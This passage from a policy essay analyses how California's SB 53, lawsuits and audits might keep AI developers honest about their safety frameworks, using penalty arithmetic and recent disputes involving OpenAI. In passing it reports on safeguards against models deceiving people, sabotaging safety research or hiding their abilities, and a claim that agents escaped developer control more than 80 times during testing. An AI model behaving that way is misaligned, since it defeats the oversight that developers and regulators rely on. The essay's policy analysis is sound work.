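Birch can still change the promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. But the law would require Birch to justify a material change publicly, so Birch must either keep the promise or openly withdraw it. This constrains Birch less than a binding contract would, but more than the old system, in which it could break the promise without changing the published policy.

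### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a dispute arose over whether a developer had broken its own framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation that followed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to keep a model with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the launch.

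OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that the safeguards were needed only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgment that the model lacked this ability, but also said that it had no definitive way to measure it.

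The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's explanation could be sincere. Safeguards against a model acting on its own make more sense when the model can work alone for long periods. But OpenAI published its narrower reading when it released the model that would otherwise have needed the safeguards, so it had a commercial reason to prefer that reading. If the company had amended the framework a month earlier, readers could have judged the change without a launch depending on it.

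The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. There seems to have been no public ruling on the allegation by mid-November 2026, so people outside the state government can't tell whether officials accepted OpenAI's reading, are still considering it, or never took up the case.

The dispute also shows why *p* must be the chance of proving a breach, which can be much lower than the chance that someone suspects one. Suppose an outsider has a 50% chance of spotting a breach, but vague wording means a spotted breach has only a 20% chance of being proved. The developer then faces a 10% chance of a penalty. Developers gain by writing vaguely if courts accept ambiguity as an excuse. Courts could instead interpret unclear promises against the company that wrote them, which would give developers a reason to be precise, though they could also respond by promising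 less.

In September, The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), from the Romanian outlet Capital, reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework calls for a risk level from one to three for each model in four categories. According to the group, OpenAI published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

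OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and said that the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. But the Midas Project said that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control. If that is right, an assessment under the older framework can't fully replace one under the newer document.

This allegation should be easier to settle than the February one, because anyone can check whether a system card gives a risk level for loss of control, but few people can tell whether a model has long-range autonomy. It is still unresolved whether OpenAI had to publish the levels or only assign them. OpenAI had split its commitments between two documents, but this didn't prevent a dispute over what the compulsory one required.

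### Promising less and saying less

If a company can be fined for breaking its promises, its lawyers may advise it to make fewer. This concern doesn't apply equally to every developer. Suppose a promise earns 3 units of goodwill, and a careful developer expects a 5% chance of having to break it, while a careless one expects 40%. Let *K* be the expected penalty for breaking the promise, calculated as the chance of discovery multiplied by the total penalty.

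The careful developer makes the promise if 0.05*K* is less than 3, so *K* must be below 60. The careless one makes it only if *K* is below 7.5.

| Expected penalty for a breach | Who makes the promise | What readers learn from the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.5 | Both types | Nothing about type |
| Between 7.5 and 60 | Only careful developers | The developer is careful |
| Above 60 | Neither type | Nothing, because nobody makes it |

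A moderate penalty for breaking a promise makes the promise more informative, because it deters careless developers from making it. A very large penalty also deters careful developers, who may have to break a promise when circumstances change. SB 53's fine alone seems more likely to be too small than too large for companies of OpenAI's size. The law's other consequences are harder to predict, and a company's lawyers may advise it to prepare for the worst case.

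The ban on false statements may also discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk, since a developer that says nothing about it can't be accused of misleading anyone. An employee who wants to discuss the danger in an interview or a blog post may have to clear every sentence with a lawyer, and a bland statement is easier to approve than a frank one. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith helps, but a company may not want to rely on it in court.

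However, SB 53 also requires large developers to address catastrophic risk in their frameworks and transparency reports, so they can't escape the ban on lying by avoiding the subject. In those documents, the penalty should do more good than harm. The law doesn't require interviews or blog posts, so people can avoid the penalty there by saying nothing. The public could get more reliable official reports but hear less from the people who wrote them.

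California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives companies another reason to be careful about what they say. The state sued on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. A company that had said less about its safeguards would have given the state fewer statements to use against it.

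Silence wouldn't have removed all of OpenAI's legal risk, though, because the state also claims that the company's testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered the community. That claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

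The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may explain why the caption omits that law.

The older laws could still lead to a larger penalty. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, 200 violations would bring the total to $1 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and the $1 million cap doesn't apply to those.

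If a developer also loses its gain whenever someone proves the lie, the honesty condition becomes *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, where *L* is now the penalty on top of the lost gain. Confiscating profits adds little deterrence when lies are hard to detect. For the $38 million lie, with a 10% chance of discovery, the further penalty must still exceed $342 million, compared with $380 million without confiscation. With a 64% chance, it must exceed only about $21 million.

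Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 doesn't let injured people sue under it, and Stanford Law School warns that relying on the attorney general alone could create a bottleneck because the office has many other duties. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, seeking court orders rather than damages (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Such lawsuits can add to the pressure on developers even if the state does nothing, though a company can't easily predict which statements a private group will challenge.

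### Who checks the statements

The honesty condition depends as much on *p* as on the size of the penalty, but SB 53 does less to raise *p*. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It expects the state to catch only fairly egregious violations.

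*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) is more optimistic about the law's design, which it describes as trusting companies to develop their own risk management while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. But it also says that California must strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. This brings it closer to the less optimistic view, because the power to check a claim deters lying only if officials have the staff, expertise and information to use it.

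The investigation of OpenAI shows what the attorney general can do after a visible incident. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) reports that the office served the subpoena in late September 2026 and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state's complaint says OpenAI later told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number doesn't mean there were 80 attacks on outside companies. The public learned it through an investigation rather than from a system card.

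The complaint also says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The attorney general's office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and published detailed technical and independent reports. The state began demanding records only after an attack that another company had detected, so a developer whose false statement never led to an incident might never receive a subpoena.

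The EU's AI Office can demand documents without waiting for an incident, and Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation. A provider that wants to hide a bad result therefore has to consider both how likely the AI Office is to ask and the penalty for lying if it does.

These powers make providers' answers more credible to the AI Office than to anyone else. The answers are confidential, so an official can resolve doubts about a provider without the public learning anything. If the Commission fined a provider and explained why, the public would learn about that provider and have more reason to believe the others. Without public fines, the public couldn't tell whether providers were answering honestly or the AI Office wasn't asking difficult questions.

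Mandatory audits could make broken promises more likely to be discovered before anything goes wrong. Suppose a framework contains 100 promises and an auditor checks ten at random. A developer that breaks one has a 10% chance of being caught, and one that breaks three has a 27% chance. Checking 50 would raise those chances to 50% and about 88%. The developer must not be able to predict which promises the auditor will check, or it could keep those and break the rest.

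Even a $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed doesn't deter a lie worth $38 million, so an audit works best if people outside the government can see the result. Customers, employees and insurers can then add their own penalties. Illinois will require public audit summaries, which people elsewhere will also be able to use. However, the developer hires the auditor, who may be lenient to keep the client.

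If audits were compulsory, developers could no longer send a signal by choosing one, and the British evidence suggests that this signal has some value. Compulsory audits still look worthwhile for checking developers' statements about their own procedures. A reader who sees that Alder volunteered for an audit can infer only that it probably has little to hide, while a thorough auditor can find out whether Birch gave its testers six weeks.
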